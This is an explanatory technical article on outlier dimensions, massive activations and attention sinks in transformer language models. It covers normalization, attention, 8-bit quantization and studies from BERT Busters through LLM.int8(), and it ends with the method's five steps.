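# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in large transformers

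## Hidden states and three kinds of extreme value

Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are three kinds of extreme value that occur inside transformer language models. A transformer represents each input token (a word or a fragment of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and updates that list layer by layer to predict the next token. Most of the numbers stay small, but a few are tens or even thousands of times larger. These large numbers appear either at the same position in the list for nearly every token or on one particular token, usually the first in the text. The tokens with the largest numbers also tend to receive most of the model's attention.

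Engineers who run models on low-precision hardware store each number in 8 bits or fewer, and a single huge value can use up the range the others need. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal vectors to work out what it has computed. They rely on the vectors' distances and directions, which a few huge coordinates can dominate.

### One token's path

A tokenizer splits the text into $T$ tokens, and an embedding table maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers. Each of the $d$ positions is a hidden dimension, which many papers call a "channel" or "feature". Stacking the vectors as rows gives a $T \times d$ matrix called the hidden state.

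The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral, as

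$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's vector before block $i$, $F_i$ is the computation inside the block, and RMSNorm rescales the vector. An attention block also uses the rescaled vectors of earlier tokens. A model with $L$ layers repeats this update $2L$ times, then normalizes once more and multiplies the result by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

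The running vector $h_i$ is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the block outputs so far. Nothing in that sum decays, so if an early block adds 2,000 to one coordinate, the 2,000 stays there until some later block adds roughly −2,000. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* notes that real models have a privileged basis, a coordinate system whose axes behave differently from random directions. In theory, the individual coordinates should not matter, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match.

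This formula describes a pre-norm layout, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its raw output back. The original transformer, introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), used post-norm, which adds the block's output first and then normalizes the sum, rescaling the stream after every block. Post-norm is harder to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that at the start of training it produces large gradients near the output layer, so the learning rate needs a careful warm-up, while pre-norm gradients are well behaved. Most large language models now use pre-norm, but they lose the rescaling after each block, so no step limits how large a number in the raw stream can get.

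### Normalization

RMSNorm divides a vector by its typical size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. For coordinate $k$ of a vector $h$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_k.$$

The denominator on the left is the root mean square of the $d$ coordinates, and $g_k$ is a learned gain for hidden dimension $k$. On the right, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same coordinates, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are a learned gain and offset. LayerNorm centers the vector before scaling it, while RMSNorm scales it without centering. The two scalings are the same when the mean is zero. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points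 out that the range of RMSNorm's outputs can be less stable because RMSNorm leaves the mean unconstrained.

RMSNorm also limits the values a block can receive. Leaving the gain aside, no coordinate can come out larger than $\sqrt{d}$, because no coordinate can exceed the length of its own vector. If $d$ is 4,096 and every coordinate equals 0.2, RMSNorm turns each into 1. If one coordinate is then raised to 2,000, it comes out at almost exactly 64, the limit, and the other 4,095 fall to about 0.006. A huge value in the stream therefore reaches the next block as a moderate one, and its main effect is to shrink the other coordinates in the same token's vector.

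### Attention and the feed-forward block

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Write $\tilde H$ for the normalized hidden state. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get queries $Q = \tilde H W_Q$, keys $K = \tilde H W_K$ and values $V = \tilde H W_V$, and then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

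The entry of $QK^{\top}$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the dot product of token $t$'s query with token $s$'s key, a score for how well they match. Dot products tend to grow with the number of coordinates per head, $d_{\text{head}}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ compensates for this. The mask $M$ is 0 where $s$ is at or before $t$ and $-\infty$ elsewhere, so no token can use later ones. Llama also rotates queries and keys according to their position in the text, a step the formula leaves out.

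Softmax converts each row of scores $z$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}.$$

The weight $A_{ts}$ is the share of token $t$'s attention that goes to token $s$, and the head's output for $t$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Modest differences in score produce large differences in share. For example, a token that scores 4 against three others that score 0 receives about 95% of the weight. The shares in every row must add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is useful. A final matrix, $W_O$, combines the outputs of all the heads into the vector that the block adds to the stream.

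The feed-forward block in most current models is SwiGLU, a design that Shazeer (2020) introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. For one token's normalized vector $\tilde h$,

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

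$W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand the $d$ coordinates to a larger number, typically three or four times $d$. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two expanded vectors are multiplied entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to $d$ coordinates. SiLU (Shazeer calls it Swish) is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The original transformer had two matrices in this block, with a function between them that set negative numbers to zero. SwiGLU has three matrices, and because it multiplies two projections of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input. Each output coordinate depends on its own row of $W_{\text{down}}$, so a few large weights in one row can produce a large value in a single hidden dimension.

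### A column, a cell and an attention pattern

The grid shows invented residual stream values for a five-token text in a model with five hidden dimensions. The last column shows the weights that one attention head assigns when it processes the final token.

| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Attention from "mats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | **−7.9** | 0.1 | **1,900** | −0.3 | **0.86** |
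| cats | −0.4 | **−8.3** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| sat | 0.1 | **−7.5** | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| on | 0.3 | **−8.8** | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| mats | −0.2 | **−8.1** | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Dimension 2 is an outlier dimension, which is a hidden dimension with unusually large values at many tokens and in many layers. It appears in the grid as a whole column. The most widely used criterion comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which is best known for finding that such dimensions appear in every layer once models reach about 6.7 billion parameters. *LLM.int8()* calls a dimension an "outlier feature" if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. The grid shows only one text in one layer, so it can only suggest that a dimension meets this criterion.

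The value 1,900, which occupies a single cell of the grid, is a massive activation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state, a definition they call loose. The 1,900 is more than 6,000 times the grid's median of 0.3, while no entry of dimension 2 comes close to meeting the definition. A token that carries massive activations, here "The", is called a spike token.

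"The" is also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. A sink appears in the attention matrix $A$ as a column of high weights, because many tokens attend to the same position. The definition doesn't involve the size of any number in the hidden state, so a model could in principle have sinks without massive activations, or the reverse.

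The threshold for calling a token a sink is less settled. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the attention that a token receives and calls it a sink if the total exceeds $\tau$ times the average over tokens, with 1,000 as an example of $\tau$. Every row of $A$ sums to one, so the average is exactly 1 at any text length, and a token in a text of $T$ tokens can receive at most $T$. With $\tau$ at 1,000, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could contain a sink, so studies of short prompts need a much lower threshold. The survey also requires the token to carry little information, which a threshold on attention can't check, since a name that many later words refer back to may draw heavy attention because it is informative.

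### Rounding to 8 bits

Quantization means storing numbers at lower precision. The simplest common method is absmax quantization, which scales a group of numbers by the largest absolute value among them and rounds to integers. For $N$ bits,

$$\bar x = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1},$$

where $X$ is the group, $x$ one of its members, $\bar x$ the stored integer and $\Delta$ the step size, or scaling constant. With 8 bits the denominator is 127. Multiplying $\bar x$ by $\Delta$ recovers an approximation of $x$. In the shorthand of the field, W8A8 means 8-bit weights together with 8-bit activations (the numbers that flow through the network), and W4A4 is the 4-bit case. Compared with 16-bit storage, W8A8 halves memory use and nearly doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, according to Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothQuant*.

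The rounding error depends heavily on which numbers share a constant. With one constant per tensor (the entire matrix), the 1,900 in the grid sets $\Delta$ to about 15, so every entry of dimension 2 becomes −15 and every ordinary value becomes 0. With one constant per token, each row has its own step, and the 1,900 affects only the row for "The". Dimension 2 still reduces precision in the other rows. In the row for "cats" the step is 0.065, so the four ordinary values fall within a range of about a dozen of the 255 available integers, and 0.1 comes back as 0.13. With one constant per column, dimension 2 no longer affects its neighbours, and the only values damaged are the four small ones that share dimension 4 with the spike.

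Per-column constants for the activations would thus handle outlier dimensions, but they are hard to apply efficiently in matrix multiplication. Each output of a weight matrix $W$ is a sum over hidden dimensions, $Y_{tj} = \sum_k X_{tk}W_{kj}$. A constant for token $t$ or for column $j$ of the weights is the same in every term, so the hardware can add up the integers first and multiply by the constant once at the end. A constant for hidden dimension $k$ can't be factored out of the sum because it changes from term to term, and fast 8-bit routines don't allow an extra multiplication for each term. The phrase "per column" is therefore ambiguous, since it can refer to the columns of the weights, where such constants are standard practice, or to those of the activations, where they cause this problem.

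### Where the values are measured

Researchers record activations at different points in the network. Sun, Chen and colleagues examine the raw residual stream, just after a block has added its output. Dettmers and colleagues track the hidden states at the attention projections and at the first stage of the feed-forward block, because those are the multiplications they want to run in 8 bits. In a pre-norm model most of those matrices receive the normalized copy of the stream. (The exception is $W_O$, whose input comes straight from the heads.)

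Normalization can change which values count as extreme. Applying RMSNorm without its gain to each row of the grid reduces the 1,900 to 2.24. The entries of dimension 2 become about −2.23 at the last four tokens and about −0.01 at "The", where the massive activation makes the row's RMS very large. The outlier dimension and the massive activation now have about the same magnitude, and neither passes its threshold. The example exaggerates the effect because, with only five dimensions, no normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{5}$ in magnitude. At a realistic width of 4,096, the limit is 64, which allows values above 6 but not above 100. Without the gain, a normalized vector would need more than 10,000 dimensions for any coordinate to qualify as a massive activation.

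Sun, Canziani and colleagues also absorb the gain into the weight matrix that follows, which leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the values measured at that point. Thresholds can mislead in the raw stream too. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that values there can grow exponentially over the layers of pre-norm models. A magnitude of 6 may therefore be exceptional in an early layer but ordinary in a late one, so two counts of outliers are comparable only if they come from the same point in the network.

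## 2021 to early 2022: a few dimensions dominate small models

Researchers first described outlier dimensions in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT-base, the version most of these studies used, has 110 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 hidden dimensions. Unlike Llama, BERT reads text in both directions, and it learns by predicting masked words. It also uses the post-norm layout, so every layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose gain and offset directly affect the size of each coordinate in the vector passed to the next layer.

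### Forty-eight parameters

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for hidden dimensions whose gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. They found two in BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381. They then set the gain and offset of both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which forces the two dimensions to zero at the end of every layer. This changes 48 parameters, less than 0.0001% of the model.

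They measured the damage on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning BERT (training it further) on each one. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points from 84.1% on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, the score fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. As a control, they zeroed random pairs of other dimensions 1,000 times, and no average score moved by more than 1.1 points. When they removed the outliers before fine-tuning instead, the model lost at most 2.9 points on any test, so BERT can learn a task without these dimensions even though it depends heavily on them once trained.

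The damage comes from losing the same dimensions throughout the model, not just from losing large parameters. Zeroing the 24 largest offsets anywhere in the model, with their matching gains, raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 3.42, while zeroing the same number of parameters at dimensions 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. Zeroing these two dimensions in only the first or only the last layer had little effect.

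The team repeated the masked-word test on six models in the BERT family. RoBERTa is Facebook's retrained version of BERT, and mBERT is a multilingual version.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outlier dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
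| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| mBERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |

The harm grew with model size from BERT-small to BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, but the larger versions also have more layers, so the intervention was applied to them more times. GPT-2 large, the biggest model in the study at 770 million parameters, was the least sensitive. Zeroing one dimension raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, and Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that larger models might be more robust. Zeroing six at once, however, multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300. These results gave little reason to attribute the harm to model size.

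### Position embeddings

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, argued that BERT's outliers start in its position embeddings, learned vectors that encode word order and are added to the token embeddings before the first layer. In their copy of BERT-base, dimension 557 holds the smallest value in 97% of all token vectors. (The dimension depends on the training run, and Kovaleva and colleagues found different ones even in two releases of BERT-base.) Dimension 557 is already extreme in the embedding of the first position, but not in the embeddings of other positions or of tokens. After the first LayerNorm, it is extreme at every token. LayerNorm works on each token separately, so it can't copy the value from one token to another, but it applies the same gain and offset to every token, and the gain at 557 is among the six largest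 in each of the first ten layers.

To test directly whether position embeddings cause the outliers, Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. In the first, a single dimension held the largest value in 83% of vectors, while the second had no such dimension. But the second model barely worked, with a perplexity of 354.0 against 4.3 for the first, because this kind of model has no information about word order without position embeddings. The outliers may have vanished because the position embeddings were missing or because the model learned so little.

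They also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and the outlier dimensions contributed most to the classifier's predictions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they defined a dimension's contribution as its weight times its value, which favours dimensions with large values.

### Rogue dimensions and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two vectors, divides their dot product by their lengths:

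$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Each hidden dimension contributes one term to this sum, and one large coordinate can outweigh all the others. Suppose two unrelated vectors of width 768 have random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, except that both have the value 50 in the same coordinate. That coordinate adds 2,500 to the dot product. The other 767 products are as often negative as positive, so they nearly cancel, and their sum is typically about 28 in either direction. Each squared length is about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so the cosine is about 2,500 / 3,267 ≈ 0.77. Without the shared coordinate it would be close to 0. Changing the 50 to 25 in the second vector alone would lower the cosine to about 0.59.

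*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this pattern in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and named the coordinates "rogue dimensions". In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than about 10%. Rogue dimensions also determine which pairs look similar. In BERT's eleventh layer, with one dimension removed, similarities computed from the other 767 explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities.

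A similarity measure dominated by one dimension would still be informative if the model also relied on that dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by zeroing one dimension at a time in a single late layer and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had little effect on the predictions. This is consistent with *BERT Busters*, which found damage when a coordinate was zeroed in every layer but little effect when it was zeroed in the last layer alone.

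The remedy is to standardize each hidden dimension over a sample of tokens:

$$z_k=\frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $k$ across the sample. A coordinate that always sits near 50 then varies around 0 on the same scale as the rest. On four sets of human ratings of word similarity, standardizing improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing by $\sigma_k$ failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary widely.

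Luo and colleagues got a similar result by zeroing the outliers in vectors they had already extracted, which raised BERT's best correlation with human ratings on STS-B from 0.586 to 0.631. The problem has persisted in newer text encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that measures that limit the influence of a few coordinates, such as rank-based ones, beat cosine on encoders whose vectors lie close together. Later work found that extreme coordinates also distort other interpretability methods.

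### Why 8-bit BERT failed

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), working at Qualcomm, encountered the same coordinates while studying quantization in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. When they rounded the weights and activations of a fine-tuned BERT-base to 8 bits with one scaling constant per tensor, its average GLUE score fell from 83.1 to 71.0, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 50.3%. Rounding only the weights did not lower the GLUE score, while rounding only the activations lowered it to 70.3.

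They then restored one kind of activation at a time to full precision, this time leaving the weights unrounded. Restoring the sum of the feed-forward block's input and output, which is the residual stream just before LayerNorm, helped by far the most. It raised MNLI accuracy from 42.7% to 82.6%, and restoring the sum only in layers 10 and 11 raised it to 81.2%. In layer 11, the block's output has a much wider range than its input because of a few hidden dimensions, which are the same from text to text. These dimensions therefore determine the step size for the whole tensor, and a smaller step would clip the outliers.

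The extreme values tended to occur at the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each sentence or passage. In one attention head of layer 11, most tokens attended to the separator because of a few coordinates of the queries and keys. Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized that attending to the separator is a harmless default when a head has no useful information to gather, and that the outliers help produce this attention. They based this on a single head and earlier work on BERT's attention, and did not test it by intervention.

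Keeping 36 of the model's 161 activation tensors at 16 bits brought the GLUE score back to 82.4. A second repair kept everything at 8 bits and reached 82.5 by sorting the hidden dimensions by range and giving each of six groups its own constant. This is a compromise between one constant per tensor and one per column, which would make the hardware rescale its running sum 768 times instead of six.

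### Token frequency

The separator is also one of the most frequent tokens in BERT's training data. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed that token frequency causes the outliers. They used a narrower definition, under which an outlier dimension must have unusually large parameters across the layers and zeroing it must reduce MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as zeroing other dimensions. A large coordinate that can be zeroed harmlessly, like the rogue dimensions in the last layer of XLNet, might therefore not count. The team replicated the earlier result over five fine-tuning runs. Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 lowered BERT-base's MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing random pairs did not change it.

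Their first evidence for the frequency explanation is that the magnitude of a token's value in an outlier dimension rises with the token's frequency in the training text. The correlation peaks at about 0.5, so frequency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance. The correlation is not always strongest in the layers where removing the dimension does the most damage. The two coincide for dimension 381, in layers 4 to 6, but dimension 308 tracks frequency in the early layers, while removing it does most of the damage in the late ones.

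To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator after every sentence, and zeroing the model's worst outlier cut MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second model's text had about a tenth as many separators, yet accuracy fell further, from 79.2% to 47.4%, the opposite of what would be expected if frequent separators drove the effect. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. For the third model, they replaced many occurrences of common words with random rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution. Zeroing this model's worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8%.

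The third result is the best evidence that frequency matters, though it comes from one training run on corrupted text. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the outliers may have mattered less because the whole model was worse. They also found that zeroing two dimensions in a Vision Transformer cut its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. That model takes image patches as input and has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

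Later work on other models supports a link between outlier dimensions and word frequency but contradicts one earlier finding. BERT predicted common words more often after Puccetti and colleagues removed its outliers. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models that predict the next token, and most of them predicted common words less often. In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 of 5,120 dimensions raised the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of models and defined outliers differently.

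### What researchers blamed by mid-2022

LayerNorm was the most common explanation. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the effect to its gains and offsets, and *Outlier Suppression* (September 2022) found milder outliers in LayerNorm's output after removing the gain. The parameters of BERT-base complicate this account. At dimension 381 the gain is among the ten smallest of 768 in every layer, and in layer 11 it is 0.19 against an average of 0.82. A gain this small shrinks the coordinate, so any amplification must come from the offset or from the blocks before LayerNorm.

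The other explanations were compatible with a role for LayerNorm. Luo and colleagues thought it passed on an irregularity that began in the position embeddings. Puccetti and colleagues saw one of BERT's two outliers act in the middle layers and the other near the end. They thought position and LayerNorm might both play a part, but attributed the outliers mainly to token frequency. When Dettmers and colleagues reviewed this work in August 2022, they listed LayerNorm and token frequency as the known influences.

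Position and frequency could explain which tokens carry the largest values, but not why those values fall on single coordinates. LayerNorm was a possible explanation for the single coordinates, because it applies a separate gain to each one. In 2023, however, Anthropic ruled out LayerNorm as the reason individual coordinates stand out and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer, which updates the weights during training.

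## August 2022: outliers in every layer from 6.7 billion parameters

The studies of BERT and its relatives covered models with fewer than a billion parameters. In August 2022, Dettmers and colleagues examined models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that outlier dimensions appeared in every layer once models reached about 6.7 billion. They were trying to make large models cheaper to run by storing the attention projections and feed-forward matrices in 8 bits, because these matrices hold about 95% of the parameters in models of that size and above. The paper was published at NeurIPS later that year as *GPT3.int8()*.

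Researchers had tested earlier 8-bit methods only on models with fewer than 350 million parameters. Dettmers and colleagues tried the most precise of these methods on OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four language tests stayed about the same in the smaller models, dropped sharply at 6.7 billion parameters and above, and fell to the level of random guessing in the largest models. The team then examined the internal workings of a set of models to find the cause.

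### Ten models and a detection rule

The set consisted of four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, and five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software. The developers used three training frameworks, and Dettmers and colleagues ran the models in two inference programs, so a bug in one piece of software could not explain the results. They excluded the attention function and the last feed-forward matrix from the count because they had found no outliers there.

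Their rule counts a dimension as an outlier if it has values with a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because, when they kept every dimension with a value that large in 16 bits, rounding the rest to 8 bits no longer raised the model's perplexity.

In small models, outliers occur in some layers for some texts, while in large models a dimension has them in most layers or in none. Dettmers and colleagues set the other two thresholds, both percentages, so that the smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension. That model's second most common outlier occurred in only one layer, so the 25% threshold had a wide margin. The paper describes the model as having 125 million parameters, but in its table the model with one outlier is the smallest GPT-2, at 117 million, and the fairseq model with 125 million has two. The results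 therefore start low partly because of how the thresholds were chosen, although that choice does not determine how the numbers change in larger models.

The table lists the ten models in order of perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier. Values in ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median outlier value |
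|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
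| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

### A jump by size, a curve by perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues describe the change between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters as a sudden "phase shift". In their text, the share of layers with outliers rises from 65% to 100% and the share of token positions affected rises from 35% to 75%, though their table lists 62% and 28% for the 6-billion model. At 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across the whole model, all in the same 6 hidden dimensions. A model of this size typically has 4,096 hidden dimensions, so the outliers occupy about 0.15% of them.

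The models on either side of the jump differ in family as well as size, since the smaller one is GPT-J and the larger one is a fairseq model. Among the fairseq models alone, the nearest sizes are 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the change could be gradual or could happen suddenly anywhere between them. The shares also don't rise steadily within that family. Outliers affect fewer layers and far fewer token positions at 2.7 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion. The team had only one trained model at each size, so they could not measure how much these shares vary between training runs.

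They also plotted the same data against perplexity and interpreted the result as smooth, roughly exponential growth as perplexity falls. They concluded that there is "nothing sudden about emergence" and that it might be predictable from trends in small models. The number of outlier dimensions supported this view, since it never fell as perplexity improved but did not always rise with model size. They argued that perplexity reflects model size along with other factors, including the amount and quality of the training data.

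The ten data points give this account only modest support. Only one model has fewer outlier dimensions than a smaller one. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has two, while the slightly smaller fairseq model has four. The share of affected layers also still rises steeply when plotted against perplexity, from 62% to 100% as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3. Both a smooth exponential and a curve with a jump could fit these points.

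The outliers also grow larger. In the fairseq family, their median magnitude is 16 at 2.7 billion parameters, 40 at 6.7 billion and 58 at 13 billion. Dettmers and colleagues regard this growth as the main reason 8-bit methods fail, since a wider range leaves most of the available integers unused. They also suggested, but did not test, that outliers might destabilize ordinary 16-bit training above 6.7 billion parameters, because products involving values near 60 can exceed the largest number the format can hold, about 65,500. Outlier magnitude also depends on the model family. The smallest fairseq model already has a median outlier of magnitude 23, more than twice that of a GPT-2 model twelve times its size.

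### Removing the outliers

Kovaleva and colleagues had tested how much BERT relied on its outliers by zeroing LayerNorm parameters. Dettmers and colleagues instead zeroed the outlier dimensions in the hidden states that enter the attention projections, and measured the effect in two ways.

The first measurement was the largest attention weight in each row of the attention matrix, which is the share that a token gives to the token it attends to most. They zeroed the outlier dimensions in one layer at a time and passed the original values on to the next layer, so that errors could not build up. On average, the largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. For the second measurement, they let the altered hidden states continue through the model and measured perplexity, which rose by 600% to 1,000%. In a model that starts at 12.45, that would mean a perplexity between 87 and 137. When they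 zeroed seven randomly chosen dimensions instead, the largest attention weight fell by no more than 0.3% and perplexity rose by about 0.1%.

The effect of removing outliers on attention does not jump at 6.7 billion parameters. Removing the single outlier dimension of the smallest GPT-2 lowers the largest attention weight from 45% to 19%. In GPT-J, which is just below the supposed threshold, the weight falls from 55% to 10%, the biggest drop among the ten models. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, it falls from 35% to 13%. Small models thus depend on their outliers for concentrated attention about as much as large ones do, even though their outliers are smaller and appear in fewer layers.

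### Rounding a vector that contains −67

In a blog post from the same month, Dettmers, the paper's first author, used a vector of ten numbers to show how one outlier makes rounding less precise for the other values. One of the numbers is −67, and the other nine have magnitudes of at most 2.11. Under absmax rounding to 8 bits, the step size is 67/127 ≈ 0.528. Without the −67, it would be 2.11/127 ≈ 0.0166.

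| Original | Stored integer | Recovered | Recovered if −67 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.23 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −0.38 | −1 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| −0.28 | −1 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −0.29 | −1 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −2.11 | −4 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| −0.53 | −1 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | −127 | −67.0 | |

With the outlier present, three of the ordinary numbers become 0 and five become 0.53 or −0.53. Only −0.53 and −2.11 are recovered correctly, because they happen to be very close to multiples of the step size. The average error over the nine ordinary numbers is about 0.14, compared with 0.003 without the outlier. A model repeats this rounding at every matrix multiplication, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

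Giving each token its own constant does not help, because the ten numbers already belong to one token. Zeropoint quantization, an older alternative to absmax, helps somewhat. It maps the smallest number in a group to −127 and the largest to 127, with a step size of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max X-\min X}{254}.$$

Absmax assigns as many integers to positive numbers as to negative ones, which leaves the integers from 2 to 127 unused in the example. The zeropoint step is 67.34/254 ≈ 0.265, about half the absmax step. Large models typically benefit in this way because most of their outlier dimensions are always positive or always negative. This is true of all six in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and six of the seven in the 13-billion-parameter model. Zeropoint is slower on hardware without a special instruction for the shift, because the shift adds extra terms to every multiplication.

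### LLM.int8() step by step

LLM.int8() removes the outlier dimensions from the 8-bit multiplication and handles them separately. Write $X$ for the hidden state, with one row per token, and $W$ for the weight matrix. The method computes $XW$ in five steps:

1. Find every column of $X$ that contains at least one value of magnitude 6 or more, and call this set of columns $O$.
2. Multiply the columns in $O$ by the matching rows of $W$ in 16 bits.
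3. Compute a separate absmax constant for each row of what remains of $X$ and for each column of what remains of $W$, and round both to 8-bit integers.
4. Multiply the integer matrices, accumulate the sums as 32-bit integers, and rescale each result by the two constants that belong to its row and column.
5. Add the results of steps 2 and 4.

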